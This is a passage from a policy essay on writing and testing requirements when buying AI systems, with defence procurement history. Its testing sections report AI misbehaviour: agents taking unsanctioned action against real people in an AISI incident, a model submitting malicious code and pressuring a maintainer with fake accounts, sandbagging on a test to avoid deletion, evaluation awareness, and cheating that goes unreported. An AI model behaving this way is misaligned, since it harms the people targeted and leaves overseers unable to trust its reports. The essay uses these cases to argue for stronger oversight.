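The formula assumes that the test claims resemble those the system will handle in use. Past claims don't reflect later changes, such as a new type of benefit or a new kind of fraud. The system itself may also differ between the test and daily use. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted versions of openly available models with copies that the company, an independent tester, ran itself, and found that 24 hosted versions scored statistically below the reference for the same model. Hosting companies compress models or cap the length of answers to save money, and sometimes they introduce bugs. The agency should test the system through the same host and with the same settings that its staff will use.

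The trials also have to be independent. Advice charities often help tenants apply and tend to reuse the same wording. If the 2,995 claims came in batches of five near-copies, the system would succeed or fail on all five claims in a batch together, and the agency would effectively have about 600 trials. That supports a limit of 1 in 200, which is five times higher than the limit the contract requires.

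An agency that buys a second AI system to check the first has to test the pair as a single system and claim only what that test supports. If each system misfiles 1 urgent claim in 1,000 and they fail independently, both will be wrong on only 1 in a million. But two language models trained on much the same text could easily share blind spots. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes a similar problem in conventional software. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program were run on a million inputs, and they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

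The agency also has to decide what counts as a failure, including whether a claim is urgent if the family has to leave in ten weeks. If caseworkers have wrongly marked 1 test claim in 1,000 as urgent, a flawless system would disagree with them on those claims and have about a 5 percent chance of passing the zero-failure test. Professional testers make such mistakes too. Artificial Analysis corrected the answers to two questions in one part of its hosting test and changed the model that grades the responses, then warned that old and new scores were not directly comparable. The agency could have two caseworkers mark each claim separately and a third settle disagreements. An independent reviewer could then hear the vendor's objections to the marking rules before anyone runs the test.

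AI systems can also give different answers to the same question. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of reasoning about scientific images, the best model got all three attempts right on 103 of 161 tasks. A contract should say whether the system must pass a test in a single run or every time the test is repeated.

### How often a model guesses

Some reliability properties vary so much between products that the choice of vendor matters more than the wording of the contract. One is the tendency to guess. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, the company measures this with what it calls the hallucination rate:

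hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The denominator is every question the model did not answer correctly, so the rate measures how often it gave a wrong answer when it should have declined. The fall 2026 figures below come from that page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

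| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in the company's overall index of capability, so a buyer who picks from the top of a general ranking can end up with a model that guesses often. Anyone copying this measure into a contract should notice a loophole, though. A model that declined every question would score a perfect zero. Argon answered about 48 percent of questions correctly and Carbon 58 percent, so some of Argon's caution came with less knowledge. The agency needs to limit both guessing and unnecessary refusals:

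> When a claim file lacks a fact that the decision requires, the system shall mark the fact as missing and send the claim to a caseworker. In a test on 1,000 claims that each lack a required fact, the system shall fill in the fact itself in no more than 50. In a test on 1,000 complete claims, it shall mark a fact as missing in no more than 100.

This test takes little work to build. The agency takes complete past claims and removes a document from each, so it knows what is missing. It should not rely on the published rates for acceptance, because a model that guesses at obscure facts may behave differently when given a claim file. The rates are more useful for deciding which suppliers to invite and how strict to be. If the agency had required a published rate below 10 percent in October 2026, only Argon would have qualified, leaving the agency to negotiate with a single supplier.

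Capability-push buying makes it easier to set a pass threshold, because the agency can first run its missing-document test on each product vendors offer and see what is achievable. An agency that prefers requirements-pull can do the same during market research.

A good result can also expire. OpenAI's rate fell from 92 to 51 percent with the release of GPT-6 Astra, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. Google's went the other way, from 4 percent with Argon to 11 percent with Carbon, even though Carbon knew more. An acceptance test describes the version that the agency tested, so the contract needs a sentence about the next one:

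> The vendor shall not change the model, its settings or its hosting until the changed system has passed the acceptance tests again.

That sentence also creates work for the agency. If the vendor updates its model every month, the agency needs almost 36,000 new urgent claims a year for the zero-failure test alone. It could freeze the version for a year, with exceptions for security repairs, if the vendor is willing to keep an old model running. It could also reuse test claims whose results the vendor has never seen.

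### Failures too rare to test

For very rare failures, no practical number of trials is enough. Butler and Finelli at NASA considered aircraft software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours between failures, so testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

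As a shortcut, engineers had proposed measuring how quickly a program improves as programmers remove bugs, then projecting the trend forward. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1 percent after the sixth. They extended that trend and calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard. Finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

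Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run fast. A benefits system seems to fit, because a computer can process years of claims overnight. But they also pointed out that someone has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to check a claim, the 2,995 trials take about 1,000 hours. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would need about 300,000 claims and 100,000 hours, which is more than 50 years of one person's work.

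If a contract requires a failure rate of "no more than 1 in 100,000", nobody will check that rate before the agency accepts the system. The agency would do better to limit the harm that a failure causes. For example, a rule that a person must look at every claim within five days protects a family facing eviction even when the system puts their claim in the wrong queue.

### Controls that work and people who use them

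Oversight properties are easier to write as tests, because ordinary software can enforce most of them. The agency might write:

> The payment system shall not stop a payment until a named caseworker has opened the reasons for the flag and approved the stop. Staff shall be able to reverse any approval within one working day. For every flag, the system shall record the model version, the reasons shown, the caseworker's decision and the time of each step. The agency shall be able to export these records without the vendor's help. A shift supervisor shall be able to stop all automated flagging within 60 seconds. New claims shall then go to caseworkers.

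To test the approval step, the agency tries to stop payments without getting approval, using every route it can find, including bulk uploads, administrator accounts and the connections that other programs use. If any attempt succeeds, the vendor fails. To test the stop control, testers press it in the middle of a large batch and check whether any claims went through afterwards. To test the records, they try to reconstruct 100 past decisions from the log alone.

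These tests can give fairly strong evidence if the approval rule is fixed code outside the AI model, because that code either blocks a payment or doesn't. If a vendor instead put "always ask a caseworker first" in the model's instructions, the system would look the same in a demonstration, but the agency would again have to count failures in thousands of trials. This is a good reason to specify the design here, despite the implied warranty that comes with it.

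Passing all of these tests proves that the control works, but provides little evidence of how people will use it. Suppose two offices have the same software, with the same certificate of acceptance, and it wrongly flags 1 in 100 honest claims. In one office, caseworkers read the reasons carefully and reject 90 percent of the wrong flags, so 1 honest claimant in 1,000 loses a payment. In the other, they reject only 10 percent, so 9 in 1,000 lose one.

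A high approval rate could mean that the flags are good or that caseworkers aren't reading them. The agency can test this by adding flags it knows are wrong to the queue, with payments protected, and counting how many the caseworkers catch. Holding the vendor responsible for the result is harder. Reviewing 40 flags a day at 12 minutes each takes a caseworker a full eight hours, and a vendor will fairly object if the agency allows half that time. The vendor's contract can cover what the vendor controls, for example by requiring that the screen show the reasons before the approval button appears, but it can't enforce staffing and training, which are the agency's job.

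A means of stopping an AI agent is useless until somebody knows there is a reason to use it, and even expert organisations can notice trouble late. During a routine test in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found unusual data transfers leaving its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents had been taking sustained action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and introduced real-time monitoring before it resumed its riskiest tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The benefits agency could add an automatic alert to its stop control, for example whenever the hourly number of flags doubles.

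### Limits that somebody will try to break

The agency's behavioural constraint barred the system from using ethnicity, or a close substitute for it, as a ground for suspicion, whatever a user instructed. The agency can test the first part with pairs of claims. Testers take 1,000 past claims, change only the name and place of birth in each, and run both versions. If the flag changes and the difference persists when they repeat the run, the system has failed. Nobody has to decide whether the original claim was honest, so the test takes far less work than one that needs marked answers. Artificial Analysis includes a similar check in its Decision Index, of whether a model's decision stays the same when the order of the options or the wording changes.

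Paired tests catch only the substitutes that testers think to vary. A system that relies on postcodes could pass a test that changes only names. The agency can reduce this problem by withholding sensitive fields from the model, though the model may need some of them, such as the address on a housing claim.

A property that must hold "whatever a user instructs" is much harder to test. A form with 40 yes-or-no fields has about 1.1 trillion possible combinations, and a computer checking 1,000 a second would need 35 years to check them all. Free text allows far more possibilities. A 20-word instruction has 10⁶⁰ possible sequences even if each word comes from a list of only 1,000 common words.

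Nor does random sampling solve the problem, as it did for reliability. A clean run of 2,995 ordinary instructions supports a claim about ordinary instructions, but a manager who wants to get around the limit will keep rephrasing until something works. The agency needs testers who do the same:

> A team that the agency chooses shall have 200 hours to try to make the system break this limit, using any input available to staff or claimants. Any breach that the team can repeat is a failure to conform. The vendor shall correct it, and the team shall have another 50 hours to test the corrected system.

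The result is that skilled people tried for 200 hours and failed. This is less satisfying than a failure rate, but a vendor and an agency can at least agree on whether it happened.

AISI's incident illustrates how easily a short test can miss a breach. The institute ran the task 122 times across several models, and agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of those runs, or about 8 percent. If every run had carried that risk, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had a 43 percent chance of seeing no unsanctioned action. The tester would have needed 36 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters, so the 8 percent figure does not describe a normal product. A contract should specify whether testers examine the model alone or the complete system with its filters on.

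An upgrade can improve one property and worsen another. With GPT-6 Astra, the guessing rate of OpenAI's models fell by almost half. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the new model, in a simulated setting with its cyber filters off, attempted forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. So the agency has to repeat the behavioural tests after an update, even if the vendor can show that accuracy has improved.

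### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy overview, describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. They gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry exam containing a planted note that warned any model with a high score would be deleted. o3 worked out the correct answers and then failed the exam on purpose.

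A buyer has more reason to worry about the opposite case, in which a model behaves well because it has recognised a safety test. A pass would then be weaker evidence than the buyer would infer from the number of trials, and running more of the same trials would not help.

It is tempting to treat failures with the same suspicion. A vendor whose model broke a limit could argue that the model knew the situation was artificial. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give good grounds for rejecting that defence. They studied Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which in the July incident had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In simulated replays, the model's reasoning often treated the targets as part of a simulation, but the justifications were invalid. It also often attacked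 in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The agency can put this in the contract:

> A breach during testing is a breach of this requirement, whether or not the system's output or reasoning describes the situation as a test.

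Testers need to watch how a model behaves rather than rely on its own account. AISI checked models for cheating, meaning reaching a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, and found that every model it checked attempted it. The models did not reliably report what they had done, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. An agency that wants to know how its system passed a test needs records of each step as well as the final answers.

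Giving evaluators deeper access to models might help. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that tests based only on inputs and outputs are losing value as models get better at telling tests from real use, and that evaluators need to see more of a model's inner workings. Few benefits agencies could use such access themselves. They could require the vendor to give it to an independent laboratory, but a vendor with thousands of other customers may refuse. AISI has also worked on making tests more realistic by building a simulated workplace for coding agents, which it says substantially reduced how often models considered whether they were being tested.

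The benefits agency can get realism more cheaply, because its real work consists of claims that it already has. For the first three months, it could run the system on live claims alongside its caseworkers without letting any flag affect a payment. Nothing in a claim file would then distinguish the trial from ordinary work. After that, it could keep sampling:

> Each month, the agency shall randomly draw 1,000 claims that caseworkers have confirmed as honest. If the system wrongly flagged more than 15 of them, it has exceeded the error limit for that month.

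The margin above 10 protects the vendor from failing by chance. A system exactly at the limit of 1 in 100 would exceed 15 wrong flags in about one month out of 20, while one with twice the permitted error rate would do so in about five months out of six. The agency may want to require two failed months in a row before it withholds payment, since the vendor would otherwise dispute the first one.

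## What did defence learn from writing safety requirements?

The US armed forces were setting numerical safety limits for nuclear weapons by the 1960s, and one of those limits is far too strict for any test to check. On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, sent the Commission two limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reproduces the wording. The probability may not exceed 1 in a billion per weapon over its lifetime in normal storage and operation, or 1 in a million per accident in an abnormal environment such as a crash or a fire.

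Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes an early Pentagon study that assumed the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended a maximum probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, it was unclear whether a stated probability applied to one weapon or all of them, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime. Some agencies calculated the probability of an explosion assuming an accident had already happened, while others multiplied that figure by the probability of an accident, which made the same weapon look much safer.

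Walske's criteria apply to each weapon, assume an accident has occurred, and cover the period before the weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming. Wolfgang's summary also defines failure as a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT.

### A limit too strict to test

Confirming a limit of 1 in a million with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 million crashes without a detonation. Wolfgang counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a detonation. Even if all 32 had fully tested a weapon's safety devices, that record would support a limit of only about 1 in 11. Many of the accidents did not test those devices, because early weapons travelled with their nuclear cores removed.

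Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of the complete weapon, therefore had to rely on the design for assurance. They had good reason to distrust the existing design. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the accident damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs. A single low-voltage switch prevented the detonation. On other flights, shorted wires or human error had turned on the same kind of switch. When Sandia's engineers began testing components in fires and impacts, they found that circuit boards melted and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. They displayed the burned boards in a room for managers and Pentagon visitors.

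The design that followed encloses the detonators in a barrier that keeps out stray electrical energy. A switch called a strong link lets the arming signal through only if it matches a complex pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce, and a wrong pattern locks the switch permanently. Since no barrier survives every fire, the designers also include a weak link, a part the weapon needs to detonate. It fails at a much lower temperature than the barrier, so a fire disables the weapon before it destroys the barrier.

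This also makes the number easier to support. Two independent subsystems that each fail once in 1,000 accidents meet the limit together, and engineers can realistically test each one to that level. However, Weaver warns that independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs.

Walske's limit shaped new weapons much faster than it changed old ones. In the late 1950s, the Army had already resisted an extra safety switch on missile warheads because any added part might stop the weapon from working when needed. Although the 1968 requirement was excellent, both the Pentagon, which had written it, and the laboratories were then reluctant to pay for retrofits. In 1990, only half the stockpile had the new protections.

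It is also hard to say how many accidents the criteria prevented. No US nuclear weapon had detonated by accident before 1968 either. The military also ended its routine flights of armed bombers that year, the day after a crash in Greenland. That removed a large source of accidents regardless of how the bombs were designed.

### Who signs for the remaining risk

Few hazards justify that much engineering. For ordinary ones, the Pentagon uses a system safety standard called MIL-STD-882, which dates from 1969. A programme lists the ways its system could hurt people, destroy equipment or damage the environment, and then ranks each hazard by severity and probability. In the 2012 edition, a catastrophic hazard is one that could kill someone, and a negligible one could cause at most a minor injury that costs no working days. The standard combines the two rankings in a matrix:

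| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose engineers expect about 1 truck in 200 to have a brake failure that kills the driver at some point in the truck's life. Under the standard's example figures, that is "occasional", so the risk is high. The contractor adds a second brake circuit, which cuts the figure to 1 in 10,000. The hazard is now "remote", and the risk drops to serious. The standard ranks this kind of fix above a warning light, and a warning light above a line in the driver's manual.

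Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk. Under Pentagon policy, only the service's top acquisition executive can accept a high risk. A programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, can accept a serious one, and the programme manager can accept anything lower. A representative of the system's users also has to agree to high and serious risks. A manager who wants to field the truck with one brake circuit therefore has to ask someone much more senior to accept the risk.

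The standard assesses software separately, by how much control it has and how bad the result could be, because its probability of failure is so hard to estimate. Software that can cause a death with no time for anyone to intervene falls into the strictest class, which requires the contractor to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and then run in-depth safety tests. If that work is missing, the programme manager must either pay for it or treat the risk as high, which again requires a senior official to accept the risk. A buyer could rank AI systems by their control over events in much the same way, but code analysis would reveal less, because a language model's behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned in training.

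MIL-STD-882 is weaker than Walske's criteria in one respect, because it forbids nothing. An official with enough authority can accept almost any risk. It also binds a contractor only if the contract cites it. Its strength is that an official must sign for the risk, so nobody can later claim that it was unknown or that someone else approved it. An agency buying an AI system could require the same signature without any help from the vendor.

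### The 1994 reform

By the early 1990s many people in government thought the Pentagon had far too many standards. *Acquisition Reform* (1994), by the congressional watchdog GAO, noted that the department had tried for over 20 years to rely on them less, with only modest success. Defence Secretary William Perry argued that the country could no longer afford a separate defence industry and was missing out on commercial advances. According to Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996), the Pentagon expected to save close to $1 billion a year.

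*Specifications & Standards* (Department of Defense, 1994), Perry's memo of 29 June, reversed the usual order of preference. Programmes had to use performance specifications, or non-government standards where that was not practicable, and could use a military specification only as a last resort, with a waiver. Perry also told the services to reduce direct oversight by replacing testing and inspection with process controls and non-government standards. He exempted the reactors on Navy ships, for which the director of naval nuclear propulsion still decided which standards applied.

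The National Academies later recorded that many people took the memo as an order to rescind military standards, though its text did not go that far. One of the standards lost was MIL-STD-785B, on reliability, which the Pentagon cancelled in 1998.

That standard, issued in 1980, had included a practice called reliability growth. A contractor starts testing at the beginning of development, looks for the cause of each failure, changes the design and tests again. The Defense Science Board's *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008), a report by outside advisers to the defence secretary, cites Pentagon data from 1980 to 1988 in which programmes that did this quadrupled the average time between failures. After the mid-1990s most development contracts dropped the practice. They still contained a reliability figure, but relied on a test near the end of development to show the product met it.

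The reform was therefore a change within requirements-pull buying. The government still specified the result it wanted, but gave up much of its control over how contractors achieved it and some of its ability to monitor them. The Board concluded from 35 years of experience that a final reliability test did not produce acceptable reliability unless a strong reliability growth programme preceded it. Many programmes found their problems during development but had neither the time nor the money to fix them before the final test.

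### What happened to reliability

The best-known comparison comes from the Department of Defense's *DOD Guide for Achieving Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability* (2005). In operational tests, where troops use a system under realistic conditions, 41 percent of systems met their reliability requirements between 1985 and 1990, but only 20 percent did between 1996 and 2000. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), an expert panel's study, repeats these figures and adds others.

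| Systems tested | Share that met the reliability requirement |
|---|---|
| Various systems, 1985–1990 | 41% |
| Various systems, 1996–2000 | 20% |
| Major Army systems, 1997–2006 | About 33% |
| 52 systems evaluated for Congress, 2006–2011 | 50% |

The rows do not form a single series, and how bad the problem looks depends a good deal on which systems are counted. The Council describes the first two rows as covering the Pentagon's largest programmes, but the 2005 guide says only that they cover "some defense systems" and takes them from an Army briefing. The Council also reports a much milder figure from the Pentagon's operational test office: 30 percent of 170 systems since 1985 had failed to demonstrate their required reliability.

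The dates make it hard to treat the reform as a natural experiment, in which events change one condition and researchers compare the results before and after. A major weapon takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so most of the systems tested between 1996 and 2000 must have begun under the old rules. Perry's memo could have hurt them only late in development, for instance if a programme cancelled its remaining growth tests to save money. Systems that began under the new rules would mostly have reached their tests after 2004. Also, 59 percent of systems missed their requirements in the 1980s, when the standard was in force.

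Staff cuts explain the end of reliability growth at least as well as the reform does. Congress ordered reductions in the acquisition workforce every year from 1996 to 1999. Between 1991 and 2007, the Army's developmental test organisation went from 1,836 soldiers to 61 and from 5,610 civilian employees to 3,076, while its contractor workforce grew by half. One major acquisition organisation cut its reliability staff from 50 people to 5. The Defense Science Board itself said the loss of experienced people, together with short-sighted savings, might be a better explanation than the reform.

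Most Navy and Air Force aircraft programmes kept their growth testing, but many of the aircraft still failed on reliability or maintenance, which is some evidence that the loss of growth testing was not the main cause. The Board blamed poor attention to initial requirements, a lack of reliability staff and a habit of leaving known problems uncorrected. The National Research Council adds that industry kept following the procedures of MIL-STD-785B after its cancellation, which makes it less likely that the cancellation alone caused the damage.

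Systems also became more complex, with far more software and more connections to other systems. This surely made reliability harder, but complexity alone does not explain the trend. The 2005 guide points out that commercial computers, electronics and cars had become more complex without becoming less reliable.

The requirements may also have been wrong. The guide lists "poorly defined or unrealistically high" requirements first among the causes. The percentages in the table measure reliability against requirements, so they can fall because products got worse or because buyers asked for more. Nobody can separate these two explanations without the actual failure rates for comparable systems.

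The reform probably did some harm, but the figures don't show how much. There is better evidence on how the government lost its ability to check contractors' work. Some contracts from the late 1990s lacked the clauses giving officials access to the contractor's test data. The Air Force's developmental testers went from writing about 200 reports a year in the 1980s to writing about 50. The Pentagon was cutting back on measurement while performance specifications were making it depend more on measuring results.

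Programmes also chose commercial parts to save money, but too often the parts could not withstand the heat or vibration of military use. The Board found that fitting a commercial product into a larger system frequently takes as much design and testing as a new product would. An agency that connects a general-purpose language model to its claims files has similar design and testing to do, even if the model works well elsewhere.

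### How the rules came back

Missed requirements eventually became expensive. The V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, needed five more years of development and over $1 billion to fix problems including poor reliability. A small Army drone flew for an average of 1.5 hours between failures serious enough to abort its mission, less than a tenth of what the Army required. A brigade would have needed 129 spare drones to keep up its operations.

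The test office, known as DOT&E, complained in 2007 that programmes had been ignoring reliability in their requests for proposals and contracts. In 2010 it explained that a company that spends more on reliability has to charge more, and will lose to a cheaper rival unless the government demands reliability from every bidder. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny found the same problem with unwritten quality, except that here it affects the choice of contractor as well as the contractor's later behaviour.

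The Board recommended in 2008 that reliability become a mandatory term of every contract and that subcontractors have the same duty. An industry committee wrote a replacement standard that year, and the Pentagon adopted it in 2009 without making it compulsory. Also in 2009, Congress required major programmes by law to plan for reliability growth. The Army added an earlier checkpoint by requiring each system to reach a set level of reliability, normally 70 percent of the final requirement, by the end of its first full test in development. From 2011, programme managers had to draw a curve of the reliability they expected at each stage and report their progress against it.

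Programmes' written plans improved quickly. In a 2010 survey that focused on programmes with recently approved test plans, 90 percent intended to collect and report reliability data. But the National Research Council found no significant improvement in the share of systems that met their requirements, and no evidence that programmes were using the data to make sure systems met them. Long development times may partly explain this, since many systems tested around 2010 had begun development in the 1990s. The Council also suspected a gap between what programmes reported and what they did.

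Officials were also reluctant to act on bad results. Of the 52 systems the test office evaluated between 2006 and 2011, half missed their reliability requirement, and the Pentagon cancelled none of them. According to the Board, officials usually knew about serious shortcomings before the final operational test but rarely delayed it, because money was short and troops needed the equipment. Some of those decisions may have been right, since an unreliable vehicle can be better than none. But contractors could see that the Pentagon would not cancel a programme for missing its reliability requirement.

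### The case against heavy requirements

The case for fewer requirements is also strong. Perry complained in his memo that the Pentagon's official indexes still listed outdated specifications that nobody should use for new designs. Keeping a standard current takes expert staff, and a bad standard can do harm when a contract obliges the contractor to follow it. Even MIL-STD-785B had critics, who thought it relied too much on finding faults in tests. It assumed that only about 30 percent of a system's reliability would come from design choices and the rest from later fixes.

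Many requirements were also unenforceable as written. The Board found that the services did not consistently state them in measurable or testable terms. Programme offices sometimes misunderstood what the troops needed and copied the mistake into the specification. A contractor could then meet every line of the contract and still fail the operational test, and the government could not claim a breach. More safety is also not always worthwhile. The test office conceded in 2010 that reliable equipment can be heavier and more expensive, and that extra reliability is sometimes of no use in battle.

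Defence officials and companies complain most often about delay. Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, argues that military buying favours elaborate requirements and long schedules over what works on a battlefield. If engineers define trustworthy AI, Plummer expects secure but brittle systems that may never reach the troops. Plummer expects lawyers' definitions to direct money into making sure someone can take the blame. Supporters of a looser approach can also point to the Predator and Global Hawk drones, which began as technology demonstrations.

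Plummer proposes instead that the people who use an AI system decide whether they trust it, through a formal assessment that every system must pass before production. The assessment would cover, for example, whether the system works with a poor network connection and fails gracefully. These are sensible questions, but they are also requirements, so the proposal mainly changes who writes them. Soldiers will notice when a system is slow or confusing, but they are less likely to notice an error that occurs once in 1,000 uses. People also often come to trust a system that has not failed them yet.

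### Requirements and testing since 2025

The Pentagon has moved a long way towards the critics' position. From 2003, major military requirements went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), where a council of senior officers reviewed and approved what each service wanted to buy. In August 2025 the department's leaders ordered an end to JCIDS. They told the council to stop approving the services' individual requirements, as far as the law allowed, and to rank the military's most important shared problems instead. They also called for earlier experiments with industry, which brings military buying closer to capability-push.

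Supporters expect the services to move faster without a second layer of approval. The services can still write strict safety requirements, and a short document from people who know the problem may be better than a long one from a committee. But the Board had wanted officials to set reliability requirements through JCIDS, and the 2009 law had named it for the same purpose. Fewer outsiders now ask whether a service in a hurry has set a reliability figure.

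Congress created the operational test office in 1983 to report on weapons independently of the officials who buy them. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support, which the Pentagon estimated would save more than $300 million a year. Congress was meanwhile considering a defence bill that would have loosened testing rules and reduced what contractors had to disclose about their costs. The Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025) objected that officials needed these testing and disclosure rules to check vendors' claims, just as the Pentagon's spending on AI was growing quickly.

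GAO has since examined the effects of the cuts. It found that weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, reliability and ability to survive attack, as Scanlon (2026) reported in July in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In August the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons testing reports. The department points to the savings from the cuts, while critics warn of costly mistakes, according to Terrill (2026) in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

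The department could make a better case for a smaller test office from this history than from cost. Operational tests come so late that designers can seldom fix the problems they find, and bad results did not stop any of the 52 systems evaluated between 2006 and 2011. Money spent on earlier testing might well achieve more. But shrinking the office does not provide earlier testing, and the public knows about those 52 systems only because the office counted and published the failures.

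## What happens when vendors propose the product?

The best evidence for capability-push buying comes from the US Air Force, which ran conventional and open competitions side by side. Both were part of Small Business Innovation Research, a federal programme that pays small companies to develop new technology. In a conventional competition, the Air Force described the product it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on aircraft. From May 2018, companies could also enter an open competition and propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

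*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) followed the applicants to see what difference an award made. A first-stage open award was worth about $50,000 for three months' work, and a conventional one about $150,000 for nine months. Winners of open awards had to find a possible customer within the Air Force and report on whether their technology could be useful there.

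### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Howell and colleagues used regression discontinuity, a method that compares applicants just above the cutoff for an award with those just below it. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because good companies win more awards and would probably have done better anyway. Three officials independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential, and the Air Force funded the highest-scoring proposals until the money ran out. The last company to get an award and the first to miss one are therefore much alike, and it is mostly the size of that year's budget that separates them. If companies just above the cutoff do better in later years than those just below it, the award is the likely reason.

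The method would fail if officials could push favoured companies over the cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no suspicious cluster of companies just above it. Scores also overlapped: 81 percent of applicants either lost despite beating a winner on one criterion, or won despite trailing a loser on one.

The main sample has 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. In simplified form, the model is:

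Y = α + β₁ · Award + β₂ · (Award × Open) + controls

Y is 1 if the company later achieved some outcome, such as a defence contract, and 0 otherwise. Award is 1 for winners, Open is 1 for open competitions, and the controls include the company's rank and the competition it entered. The effect of winning a conventional award is β₁, and the effect of winning an open one is β₁ + β₂. For later defence contracts outside the research programme, β₁ was −8.6 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and β₂ was 20.0. An open award therefore raised a company's chance of such a contract by 11.4 points.

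| Later outcome | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the programme | +11.4 points | None detected |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | None detected |
| Any patent | +8.9 points | Negative, weak evidence |
| Patent of above-median originality | +7 points | None detected |
| Further awards from the same programme | None detected | Positive, weak evidence |

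The last row matters to policymakers because some companies rely on repeated research awards and never sell the military anything it can use. Conventional awards seem to have encouraged this, although they were three times as large.

Open competitions also attracted companies that tended to be smaller and were more often based near venture capital investors. To check whether this difference explained the results, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied to a conventional competition before entering an open one. An open award raised their chance of a later defence contract by 15.1 points. Within the conventional programme, winners also patented more when the Air Force had described the product loosely. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimate of 11.4 points has a wide margin of error and, on the most cautious assumptions, hidden differences between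 applicants could account for about half of the gap between open and conventional awards in later defence contracts.

Their explanation is that companies knew about useful technology that the Air Force had never heard of, and an open award let them demonstrate its value. Anduril, now a large maker of military drones and software, won its first government contract this way in 2019.

### No measure of safety

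None of these outcomes measures safety or reliability. A later defence contract comes closest, since a buyer might avoid a company whose product had failed, but the study links the contract to the company, not the technology. For example, Aevum, a rocket company, won an open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract in September, before a three-month study under the first award would normally have ended. Venture investors and patent examiners do not check failure rates, and the Air Force did not score safety as a separate criterion when it evaluated the proposals.

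The study is therefore good evidence that open calls find new suppliers and ideas, but it doesn't show whether the resulting products are safe. It also gives no reason to drop safety requirements. The conventional competitions specified which product to develop. A benefits agency could leave that choice entirely to vendors and still require no more than 1 wrong flag per 100 honest claims. This requirement might deter some new companies, but the experiment cannot show how many because the Air Force did not vary its safety requirements.

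An open award also pays for a report, and a bad report rarely hurts anyone. The risks come when people start using the product.

### One firm requirement for Global Hawk

In a technology demonstration, such as those that produced the Predator and Global Hawk drones, the military tries out a technology with its own forces before it writes formal requirements.

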